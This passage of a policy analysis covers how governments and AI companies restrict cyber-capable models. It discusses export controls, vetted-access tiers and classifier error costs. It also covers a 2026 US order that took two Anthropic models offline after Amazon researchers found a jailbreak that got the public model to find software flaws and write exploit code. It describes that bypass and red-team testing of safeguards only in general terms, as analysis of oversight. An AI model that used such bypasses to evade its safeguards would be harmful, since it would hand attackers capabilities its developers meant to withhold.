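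If a country bans its own developers from openly releasing a model, the ban is useful only until someone abroad publishes a similar one. Once that happens, the ban prevents very little misuse and still hinders the country's own researchers.

### Where export controls can reach

An export control requires a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or information abroad. These controls work while somebody still holds the item. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

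The weights are easiest to control before publication. The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered exports of the weights of some advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The government never enforced the rule, and the Commerce Department formally rescinded it in November 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

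The November rule targets an earlier stage, training, by restricting exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in certain countries, including China. If the rule works, it could lengthen the lag by making the next generation of Chinese open models slower or more expensive to train. It cannot affect models that developers have already trained.

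Governments can also try to control hosted access, as the United States did in June 2026 when it required a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Khawam reports that Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. A rule based on something the company had already verified, such as membership of an approved organisation, would have been easier to apply selectively.

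When a model's weights are published, users may not have to go through a company to use it. An essay in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would end open access, because developers would have to check who their customers are, and would do little about misuse at home. Export controls don't cover an American criminal who downloads an American model, because nothing is exported.

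US controls on American model weights also don't stop a Chinese company from publishing its own. A September 2026 Lawfare essay quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations had signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. If the government penalised American companies that host Chinese models, ordinary businesses would find the models harder to use, while a skilled attacker with a saved copy would be affected least. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) makes the related objection that defensive AI tools spread more widely when businesses can choose between open and closed models.

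### How Anthropic and Google vetted their users

Anthropic and Google both limited powerful cyber capabilities in 2026, but they divided their users differently. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it gave the public and vetted defenders the same underlying model with different safeguards. Google gave different users access to its new model at different times. It announced the model on 30 September, with early access only for a vetted group of cybersecurity experts and the US government (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). On 13 October, it opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

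Google also runs a longer-lasting scheme, the Fairwind Program, which offers a specialised cyber model to approved defenders. Google had published no selection criteria when it restricted an earlier cyber model in July, according to TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026). Fairwind followed on 2 September with more than 650 partners, according to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026). When Argon became generally available, Google said it would add hundreds more partners.

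| Arrangement | What vetted users get | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The model with its cyber safeguards lifted | The same model, with classifiers that pass risky requests to a weaker one |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Access 13 days before the public | The model from 13 October |
| Fairwind Program | A model specialised for finding and repairing software flaws | Google's general models, which cloud customers can use with its repair tool |

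Anthropic's launch tests suggested that the safeguards on the public version removed its dangerous cyber ability, which would justify having two versions. The tests were good evidence about ordinary users but weak evidence about determined attackers, because the testers did not try to evade the safeguards and a jailbreak emerged in the month of the launch.

Google pointed to Argon's leading ability to find and fix critical flaws. In its main example, reported in eNCA's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), early testers found a flaw in hospital software that had exposed sensitive personal information and that other advanced models had missed. The example compares Argon with existing models, as a case for marginal risk should, but it is a single success by defenders and does not show how much more damage attackers could do with the model.

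Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers much more, including cyber threat scenarios, outside testing, and how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks. Google has been cautious about turning such work into a harm figure. In an earlier safety report, on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind called its harm estimates for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios highly uncertain because data were lacking. It used the estimates to set priorities and roughly gauge the possible harm.

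Google gave defenders early access so that they could repair their systems before attackers got the same tools, but thirteen days is a short time for that. A hospital that needs 60 days to test and install a repair would be about a fifth of the way through when Argon became public. The delay may have mattered little, because Google designed Argon to refuse requests that could help with cyberattacks, so the delay was useful mainly against people who could get past those refusals. Google could show what the delay achieved by reporting how many serious flaws the early users repaired before 13 October.

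### Whether proposed tiers follow measured risk

Two proposals would replace such company decisions with general rules. One of them, MAIAM, has three tiers. Models for learning would have deliberately limited abilities and be open to anyone. More capable models for research and development would require registration and identity checks that become stricter as capability rises. The most advanced models would be available only to vetted organisations, all use would be recorded, and the weights could not be downloaded.

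An assessor would assign a model to the strictest tier indicated by any of its capability, autonomy, field of use, or purpose and safety record. The autonomy scale runs from 0, for a system that only answers prompts, to 4, for one that can acquire resources, create other agents or change how it runs. A system at level 3, which acts for long periods with delegated authority, moves towards the strictest tier even if its other abilities are modest.

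The assessor would rely partly on evidence about risk, including past incidents, tests of dangerous abilities, and whether the safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away. But the criteria mostly describe the hazard. They leave out how many people would misuse the model and what those people could already do with other tools. A shop's stock-ordering agent could score high on autonomy because it places orders for weeks without supervision, even though it would be of little use to an attacker. A model can also drop out of a tier defined as "at or near the frontier" when a better one appears, without becoming any less dangerous.

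Özcan and colleagues would tie openness more directly to risk by letting developers release the weights of advanced models only with credible evidence that they can effectively reduce the risks. They argue against treating all open models alike, because some of the ten most downloaded text models were about 400 times larger than others. They also point out that the industry has no common standard for release, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. Without such a standard, an assessor cannot say what would count as enough evidence. Like MIRI's standard, a demand for demonstrated safety could become a ban on the most capable open models.

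Either proposal could come closer to measuring risk if assessors estimated, for each dangerous ability, what a wider access level would add to current alternatives. They would need estimates of attackers, working safeguards and detection times like those in the website example, which a capability score alone could not provide.

### Putting the costs on the same scale

Suppose a hosted service has ten million sessions a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly interrupts 2% of the others. It stops 990 harmful sessions and interrupts about 200,000 harmless ones. If each wrongful interruption wastes $5 of somebody's time, the false alarms cost $1 million a month. If one in 100 of the stopped harmful sessions would have led to a $200,000 loss, the classifier prevents about $2 million of harm a month and is worth having. Halving the false alarms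 would save $500,000 a month without letting more harmful sessions through.

Anthropic's experience suggests that narrower safeguards can restrict far fewer requests. When it narrowed its biology safeguards in August, it had evidently decided that most of the requests it had been diverting to a weaker model did not need the restriction.

A vetting process involves a similar choice. Suppose 10,000 organisations apply for a cyber model, and 20 of them are fronts for criminals. A strict process rejects 10% of the genuine applicants and admits one front. A looser one rejects 2% of the genuine applicants and admits five fronts. If each rejected genuine applicant loses $20,000 a year to flaws it could have found with the model, the strict process costs genuine applicants about $16 million a year more and keeps out four more fronts. It is worthwhile only if each of those fronts would do more than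 about $4 million of harm a year, which is roughly the loss given in the earlier cyber table for one successful takeover of a large firm's network.

The rejected applicants may also be the ones who most need help. Fairwind gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. Member organisations can give access only to their internal security teams, according to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* page. A freelance researcher who reports flaws in other people's software would struggle to qualify. Google offers partial substitutes, and its charitable arm has put $36 million into 35 clinics that give free security help to more than 1,250 US hospitals, school districts and utilities.

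The vetter's power is harder to measure in dollars. Applicants to Fairwind contact their Google Cloud account team, so the company that decides who gets the model also sells applicants other services. A rejected organisation could reasonably ask whether its spending affected the decision. MAIAM would have independent bodies certify the tiers, but officials can also favour allies or shut out critics. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether US law treats model weights as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. A vetter could make its power easier to check by publishing its criteria, giving reasons for each rejection and letting an independent body hear appeals.

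### Measurements that would show whether a gate works

These calculations used invented error rates, and companies have published real figures for only some of the quantities in them.

| Measurement | Examples of what the companies have published |
|---|---|
| False acceptances: unsuitable applicants who pass the checks | Google lists background checks and a bar on reselling access, but its Fairwind page gives no error rate |
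| False rejections: genuine applicants turned away | Flynn gives the number of Fairwind partners but not the number of applicants |
| Jailbreak success: how often attackers get past the safeguards | Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique found in June in over 99% of cases, and Google's Argon report covers jailbreak resistance |
| Harmless requests blocked | More than 95% of Fable sessions triggered no handover, though Anthropic did not say how many of the rest were harmless |
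| Detection time: how long misuse continues before someone stops it | Anthropic keeps vetted users' traffic for 30 days, which makes later investigation possible but doesn't measure speed |
| Stolen or shared accounts | Google requires login methods that resist phishing and makes partners track employees' use, which are rules and not results |

A company can measure false acceptances by paying testers to apply under false identities, but it needs many testers. If 20 apply and the checks reject them all, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 14%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 rejections in a row. The testers should also resemble the attackers of concern, because a front company with real staff and several years of accounts is much harder to detect than a stolen name.

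Jailbreak success rates should be read alongside detection times. If a technique works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who can try it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If the company closes the account after ten blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 10%, unless the attacker can easily open another. An outside auditor could check both figures by attacking the service without warning the staff who monitor it. The company could then publish the success rates and detection times but keep the successful methods private until it had blocked them.

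## The United States order of June 2026

Governments sometimes have to decide about a model before anyone has measured how well its safeguards work. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement for foreign users. This led Anthropic to shut off both models for everyone for about 18 days. The case is a hard test of the three positions because officials had about a day to consider the report that prompted the order, and outsiders still cannot see most of their evidence.

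### From launch to withdrawal

Relations between the White House and Anthropic were already tense. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House said it had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party could use Mythos. A source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off a global telecoms firm without any such threat.

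On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy had first mentioned the problem on a White House call about something else, and that he told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's most advanced models.

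| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the bypass |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's letter reaches Anthropic at 5:21 pm, and users lose access by about 10 pm |
| 18 June | Four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, ask the department for its evidence |
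| 23 June | A customer of Anthropic sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets more than 100 US institutions use Mythos 5, and OpenAI limits its new GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores Fable 5 worldwide |

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on 12 June. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official says the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source says the government called at 1 pm, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the bypass and refused to fix it. People close to the company deny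 that it refused.

Officials cited Anthropic's attitude as a reason for the order. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A slow response is evidence of how a developer might handle the next flaw, but not of how dangerous this flaw was.

### The evidence on each side

The Amazon researchers had found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon says it does not share details of its discussions with governments.

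Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model the company tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart. This is an argument about marginal risk, with current models as the baseline.

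The comparison is relevant, but it shows only that weaker models could find the flaws the researchers found. The same technique might have let Fable 5 find others that weaker models could not. Suppose weaker models would miss one in ten of the flaws Fable 5 could find this way, and the report had listed ten flaws chosen at random. There would still be a 35% chance (0.9^10) that weaker models could find all ten.

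The flaws in the report were not a random sample either. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by founder Katie Moussouris, explains that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code with planted flaws. Such code is suitable for testing whether someone can get past a safeguard, but less useful for testing whether a model can find unknown flaws in important software, the ability that made Mythos worrying. A better test would apply the technique to software in which only Mythos-class models have found flaws. Neither Anthropic nor any official has described such a test.

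Moussouris says she appears to be the only outside expert to have read the Amazon report, which Anthropic gave her. She sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. According to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2026), she says Anthropic is not paying her. She calls the behaviour routine defensive work that needed several manual steps. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* quotes an earlier comment in which she said people could use the output to find flaws and develop it into code demonstrating an attack. Both descriptions can be true, because a script that tests a repair can also help an attacker.

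More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris says the colleagues who signed with her had not read the report. The letter is weak evidence about the bypass, though it is good evidence that defenders valued the models.

The government described the danger in several ways. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that its letter named military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives the government's account that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti,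 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said suspected Chinese access to Mythos was part of the reason for the controls. Anthropic says the White House did not raise this suspected access in their talks about the workaround and the controls.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, gave the clearest on-the-record statement in July. He told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). If that evaluation showed that the bypass exposed Mythos's full abilities, Anthropic's comparison covered only a harmless part of the problem. But officials have not released any results, and they had only about a day to test the bypass between Jassy's warning and the letter.

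| Claim | Who makes it | What others have confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models could find the same flaws | Anthropic, from its own tests | Moussouris and other experts say rival models have similar abilities, but have not published a comparison |
| The government cleared Fable 5 for release | Anthropic says it had explicit approval, while one source close to it says only that officials did not object | No official has confirmed either version |
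| Nobody had found a technique that unlocked a wide range of cyber abilities | Anthropic | Officials dispute it, without published evidence |
| The bypass opened Mythos's full cyber abilities | The government's side, in press reports | Moussouris's account of the report contradicts it |
| The new safeguard blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | A US official says government agencies reviewed the changes, but gives no figure |

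### What ended the controls

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had solved the problem. A US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) said the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found the first changes inadequate. Anthropic made further changes, and agency heads gradually approved them.

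The government restored access to Mythos 5 first. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He reserved the right to change the list of partners at any time. Four days later he withdrew all the controls, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong hands. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

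The main technical change was the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the remaining cases the model may give information too general to help an attacker. The figure covers only this technique, so it does not show how well Fable 5 would resist a new one. Anthropic also reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when it ordered the shutdown, though they could still have considered this particular gap serious.

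The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests, and some routine coding and debugging now goes to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic promised to reduce these false alarms but did not say how many there were. Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to remove the behaviour would weaken the model for defenders.

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin, so that someone who gets slightly past them reaches only those requests. It says the Amazon technique reached only this margin. If that is right, a successful bypass does not by itself show that a dangerous ability has become accessible. A regulator that only counted bypasses could penalise a cautious developer, because a wider margin gives testers more harmless behaviour to unlock.

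At the same time, Anthropic committed to giving government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also committed to telling officials about significant jailbreaks, providing computing power for government tests and monitoring reports of jailbreaks around the clock. The company announced no nationality checks. Fable 5 returned to users globally, and Lutnick's notice removed the licence requirement for foreign nationals both inside the United States and abroad.

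### The legal grounds

The order was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security can use to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* notes that the Commerce Department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The government did not publish this letter, but Bloomberg published a copy on 16 June, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* discusses.

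Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. An export regulation lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this second power.

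Mayer Brown, a law firm, also explains that the order was novel because the department had never treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The department had also never treated remote use as an export. Someone who sends a question to Fable 5 receives an answer, while the weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. The order was also unusually broad because its licence requirement covered every foreign person in the world, whereas the regulation on military intelligence concerns listed countries.

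The department could argue that access can become a transfer of technology, because a foreign developer can train its own model on a large number of the original model's answers. The Harvard essay questions this argument. Under export rules, giving a program's machine-readable code to a foreign national in the United States does not count as an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

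In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He suggests that some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed to carry out a cyberattack. But a ban on all foreign use would then require showing that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, so the legal argument depends on the same disputed facts as the security argument.

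Legion LegalTech, a small San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, challenged the order in court. It used Fable 5 to build and run its product, and its software team included Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* confirms that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether the department had this power.

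Kessler told the House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. He added that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for sharing new models, which the president set up by executive order on 2 June.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI went through a version of that process on 26 June, when it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, about 20 according to Quartz (2026), because two White House offices wanted to test the model's security before a wider launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". OpenAI said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, businesses and defenders. As of 3 July, OpenAI had not released the model more widely.

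The government based its request on what GPT-5.6 might do, since the stated purpose was to find out how secure the model was. The request was much less disruptive than the order to Anthropic because OpenAI could plan for it and customers did not lose a tool they were already using. OpenAI called the limit voluntary, but it agreed two weeks after the government forced a competitor's best models offline.

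An administration official told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. That is a capability threshold, but the official did not say how the government would measure it, so a developer cannot tell from the statement whether its next model would be covered.

### Scoring the bypass

Governments and companies had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. After restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft severity scale that it is developing with partners. The scale's four criteria can be applied to both accounts of the Amazon technique.

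| Criterion | What it measures | On the account of Anthropic and Moussouris | On the government's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond existing tools | None, because weaker models could do the same | High, because it opened Mythos's full cyber abilities |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or attack it works for | Narrow, though it worked on more than one flaw | Wide |
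| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI an attacker needs to turn it into an attack | Fairly low, because it took several manual steps | Not described |
| Discoverability | How easily attackers can learn the technique | Low while the report was confidential, higher after press coverage | The same |

An assessor adds up the scores and converts the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however simple or well known it is. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would therefore get the lowest rating. On the government's account, it would rate much higher, perhaps near the top. The scale can't be used to determine which account is right, but it narrows much of the dispute to what an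 attacker could do with the technique that they could not do with other available tools, which testers could check.

A jailbreak's severity score changes as other tools improve. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it. This scoring method is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond, but because the baseline moves, each new jailbreak could score zero while the total danger from AI grew.

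An assessor may raise the calculated level, for instance if a jailbreak reveals a critical new flaw or the developer has no quick way to block it, but may not lower it. This helps if the criteria miss something, but not if the capability score is wrong. Developers would rather find that jailbreaks of their own models add no capability, so an outside tester should set that score. The draft also does not specify when governments should act. A severe jailbreak that the developer blocks within an hour may cause less harm than a moderate one that thousands of criminals use for a month.

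### What each position would have advised

People who would restrict a model only when it is shown to add risk would have wanted a comparison with other models before any order. On the public evidence, they would have left Fable 5 online while Anthropic fixed the bypass. They would have supported a restriction if the government's tests had shown that the bypass gave users abilities they could not get elsewhere. They therefore object partly to the secrecy of the evidence, because nobody outside the government can check whether it met their standard.

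The House members who wrote to Lutnick asked for much of this evidence. In their letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether the department had tested them all against the same standard, and what would lead it to lift the controls.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates that a public Mythos Preview would add $18 billion a year more harm than a model unable to complete the simulated network attack, or about $49 million a day. If the bypass had given every attacker abilities like those of Mythos Preview, closing Fable 5 for 18 days would have prevented about $0.9 billion of harm. If officials thought there was a 10% chance of this, the expected reduction in harm was about $5 million a day.

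Anthropic said the model was available to hundreds of millions of people. A loss of five cents a day for each of 100 million users would cancel out that saving. If officials were certain that the bypass opened those abilities, the break-even loss would be about 50 cents a day per user. The harm estimates are too weak to settle the matter. They leave out espionage and barely account for rare disasters, but they also overstate how quickly attackers would have learned a confidential technique. Still, the calculation suggests officials needed strong evidence about the bypass to justify closing the whole model, and should have seriously considered a cheaper measure.

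One such measure was to send every request that might involve software flaws to a weaker model until the tests were finished. It would have interrupted some ordinary debugging, because the bypass used requests that looked harmless. But few Fable sessions had ever triggered a handover, so most people would probably have noticed little.

People who favour restriction before the evidence is complete would have had more sympathy for the government. It had a credible warning from a company that knew the model well, and nobody can retrieve stolen data or a copied ability. They could reasonably have supported a pause of a few days for testing, though they would also have wanted a review date and a stated condition for ending it. Their case for restriction is weaker here than for open weights because Anthropic still controlled the model.

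### Capability, users and duration

The order restricted much more than the reported capability. The concern was that Fable 5 could help people find and exploit software flaws, but the shutdown also stopped people from using it to write reports or analyse data. The case for closing Mythos 5 was even weaker, because its vetted users already had the cyber capabilities that a bypass of Fable 5 might have exposed. Suspected Chinese access could justify checking the list of partners and suspending doubtful ones. The letter of 26 June took a similar approach by naming approved organisations, but it came two weeks after the order had cut everyone off.

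Nationality was a poor way to identify dangerous users. As worded, the order did not stop an American criminal from using Fable 5, but it excluded Legion's Canadian programmers, Anthropic's own foreign staff and the UK AI Security Institute, which was testing the models. A nationality rule better fits the letter's concern about foreign military intelligence, although a spy agency could use an American front company. The department may have used nationality mainly because export law let it act quickly. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, when Amodei realised that the order meant taking the models offline, Lutnick told him that this was the goal.

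It is harder to judge whether 18 days was too long. If the bypass added nothing to what weaker models could do, even one day was unnecessary. If it opened Mythos's full abilities, the closure lasted about as long as the repair and the government's checks. Officials used the time to test the safeguards, which produced information, but they did not announce in advance what would end the closure. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials at first demanded safeguards nobody could bypass, a standard that many security experts think no current model can meet. The government eventually accepted a classifier that, by Anthropic's account, falls slightly short of that standard even for one known technique. If the government had set such a target on 12 June, Anthropic would have known from the start what to build.

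## What laws and bills accept as sufficient evidence

A law can settle in advance questions that officials had to improvise answers to in June 2026, such as how much evidence justifies a restriction and what will end it. California's legislature tried this in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits of advanced models and banned the release of any that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, although he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), several states then turned from liability towards transparency. The laws that California and New York later passed require companies to publish evidence about their models, but do not let officials keep a dangerous model off the market.

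### How the laws define a catastrophe

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses much the same definition. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, did too, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

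These definitions specify how severe a harm must be but not how likely, so they are not risk thresholds as Koessler and colleagues use the term. A company, and perhaps later a judge, has to decide whether a one-in-1,000 chance per year is "material".

The words "single incident" exclude most of the cyber harm in the estimates discussed earlier. Those estimates include $12 billion a year from extra ransomware attacks and network takeovers at large firms, but the average successful attack costs $4 million, far below the $1 billion threshold. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, left out the single-incident condition. Under that draft, 250 such attacks might together have reached the threshold. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the same effort, restored the condition.

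The definitions also specify how the harm must come about. SB 53 counts expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight or has escaped human control. A criminal gang that used a model to plan a billion-dollar cyberattack but directed every step itself would probably fall outside the definition. FRONTIER's July version closed this gap by adding help with cyber weapons.

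Both SB 53 and FRONTIER compare a model's help with what people can already get elsewhere. Under California's SB 53, information does not count against a model if people can find it in much the same form from a source other than an AI foundation model, so a company cannot excuse its own model by pointing to a rival's. The July summary of FRONTIER, the federal bill, refers to assistance "not otherwise publicly available" and does not exclude help from other AI models. Read literally, this would mean that after one careless release of an open model, the same help from any later model would not count. Adding SB 53's short exclusion to the federal bill would fix this.

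The texts also differ on which events a company must report. SB 53 does not treat the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident if nobody is hurt. FRONTIER's July summary lists theft of weights among the events to report, without requiring an injury. Under the federal approach, officials would learn of a theft while they could still prepare for misuse of the stolen model.

### State and European rules

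California's SB 53 is a law that requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to recognise dangerous capabilities. They must also report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General can seek penalties from those that do not comply (TechBriefly, 2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of a consensus around such frameworks.

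To justify a penalty under this kind of law, the Attorney General has to show that a company broke a reporting duty, misled the public or ignored its own framework. Strong evidence that its model is dangerous is not enough by itself. A broken promise would be much harder to prove if the company had promised only to "consider appropriate measures" than if it had promised to withhold any model above a clear threshold, although the model covered by the vaguer promise might be more dangerous. The law encourages companies to be honest about their promises, but it also gives them a reason to promise less.

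Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect the way California applies the law to affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. If state officials reject vague thresholds, other governments will have usable examples to copy.

The European Union asks developers for more justification. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses systemic risk. A developer can contest this only with well-supported arguments that its model is an exception. The voluntary code of practice of July 2025 gives companies one way to meet their duties. A signatory defines risk levels in advance, based on measurable capabilities, and may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. Otherwise it must add safeguards, limit access or withhold the model. Signatories must also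 bring in independent evaluators in many cases.

Each company still decides how much risk is acceptable, so two signatories can reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. As a check on this, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to evaluate models itself, ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer that refuses.

### The June executive order and the unpublished framework

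President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 relies on a government test instead of the developer's own judgement. It told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have reached the classified threshold. Developers who take part give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before their first release to "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure.

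The order leaves biology out of this benchmark, and compliance is voluntary. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used other means to force Anthropic's best models offline, so a company could reasonably doubt that it was free to refuse. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the administration's approach as already close to a licensing system.

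The White House finished a framework for these tests by its deadline of 1 August but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. According to CBS News, the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. A smaller developer whose model might cross the threshold therefore had no published text to plan around.

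In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a separate accord with the White House. It had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to form internal safety monitoring teams and hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027, and to aim for a board committee to review compliance by then. These pledges are voluntary too, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor hired in December who reports the following autumn could be describing a model the company has since replaced.

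### Three proposals before Congress

Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would replace voluntary arrangements with legal powers. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of these bills. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, but Obernolte has so far not formally supported the revision. The July version would have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. The revised bill drops that restriction, which conflicted with stronger state laws, and,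 as Hashim and colleagues note, sets no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December, would create a licensing system that requires developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release or internal use.

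| Instrument | What triggers action | Who produces the evidence | Who has to justify what | What officials can limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
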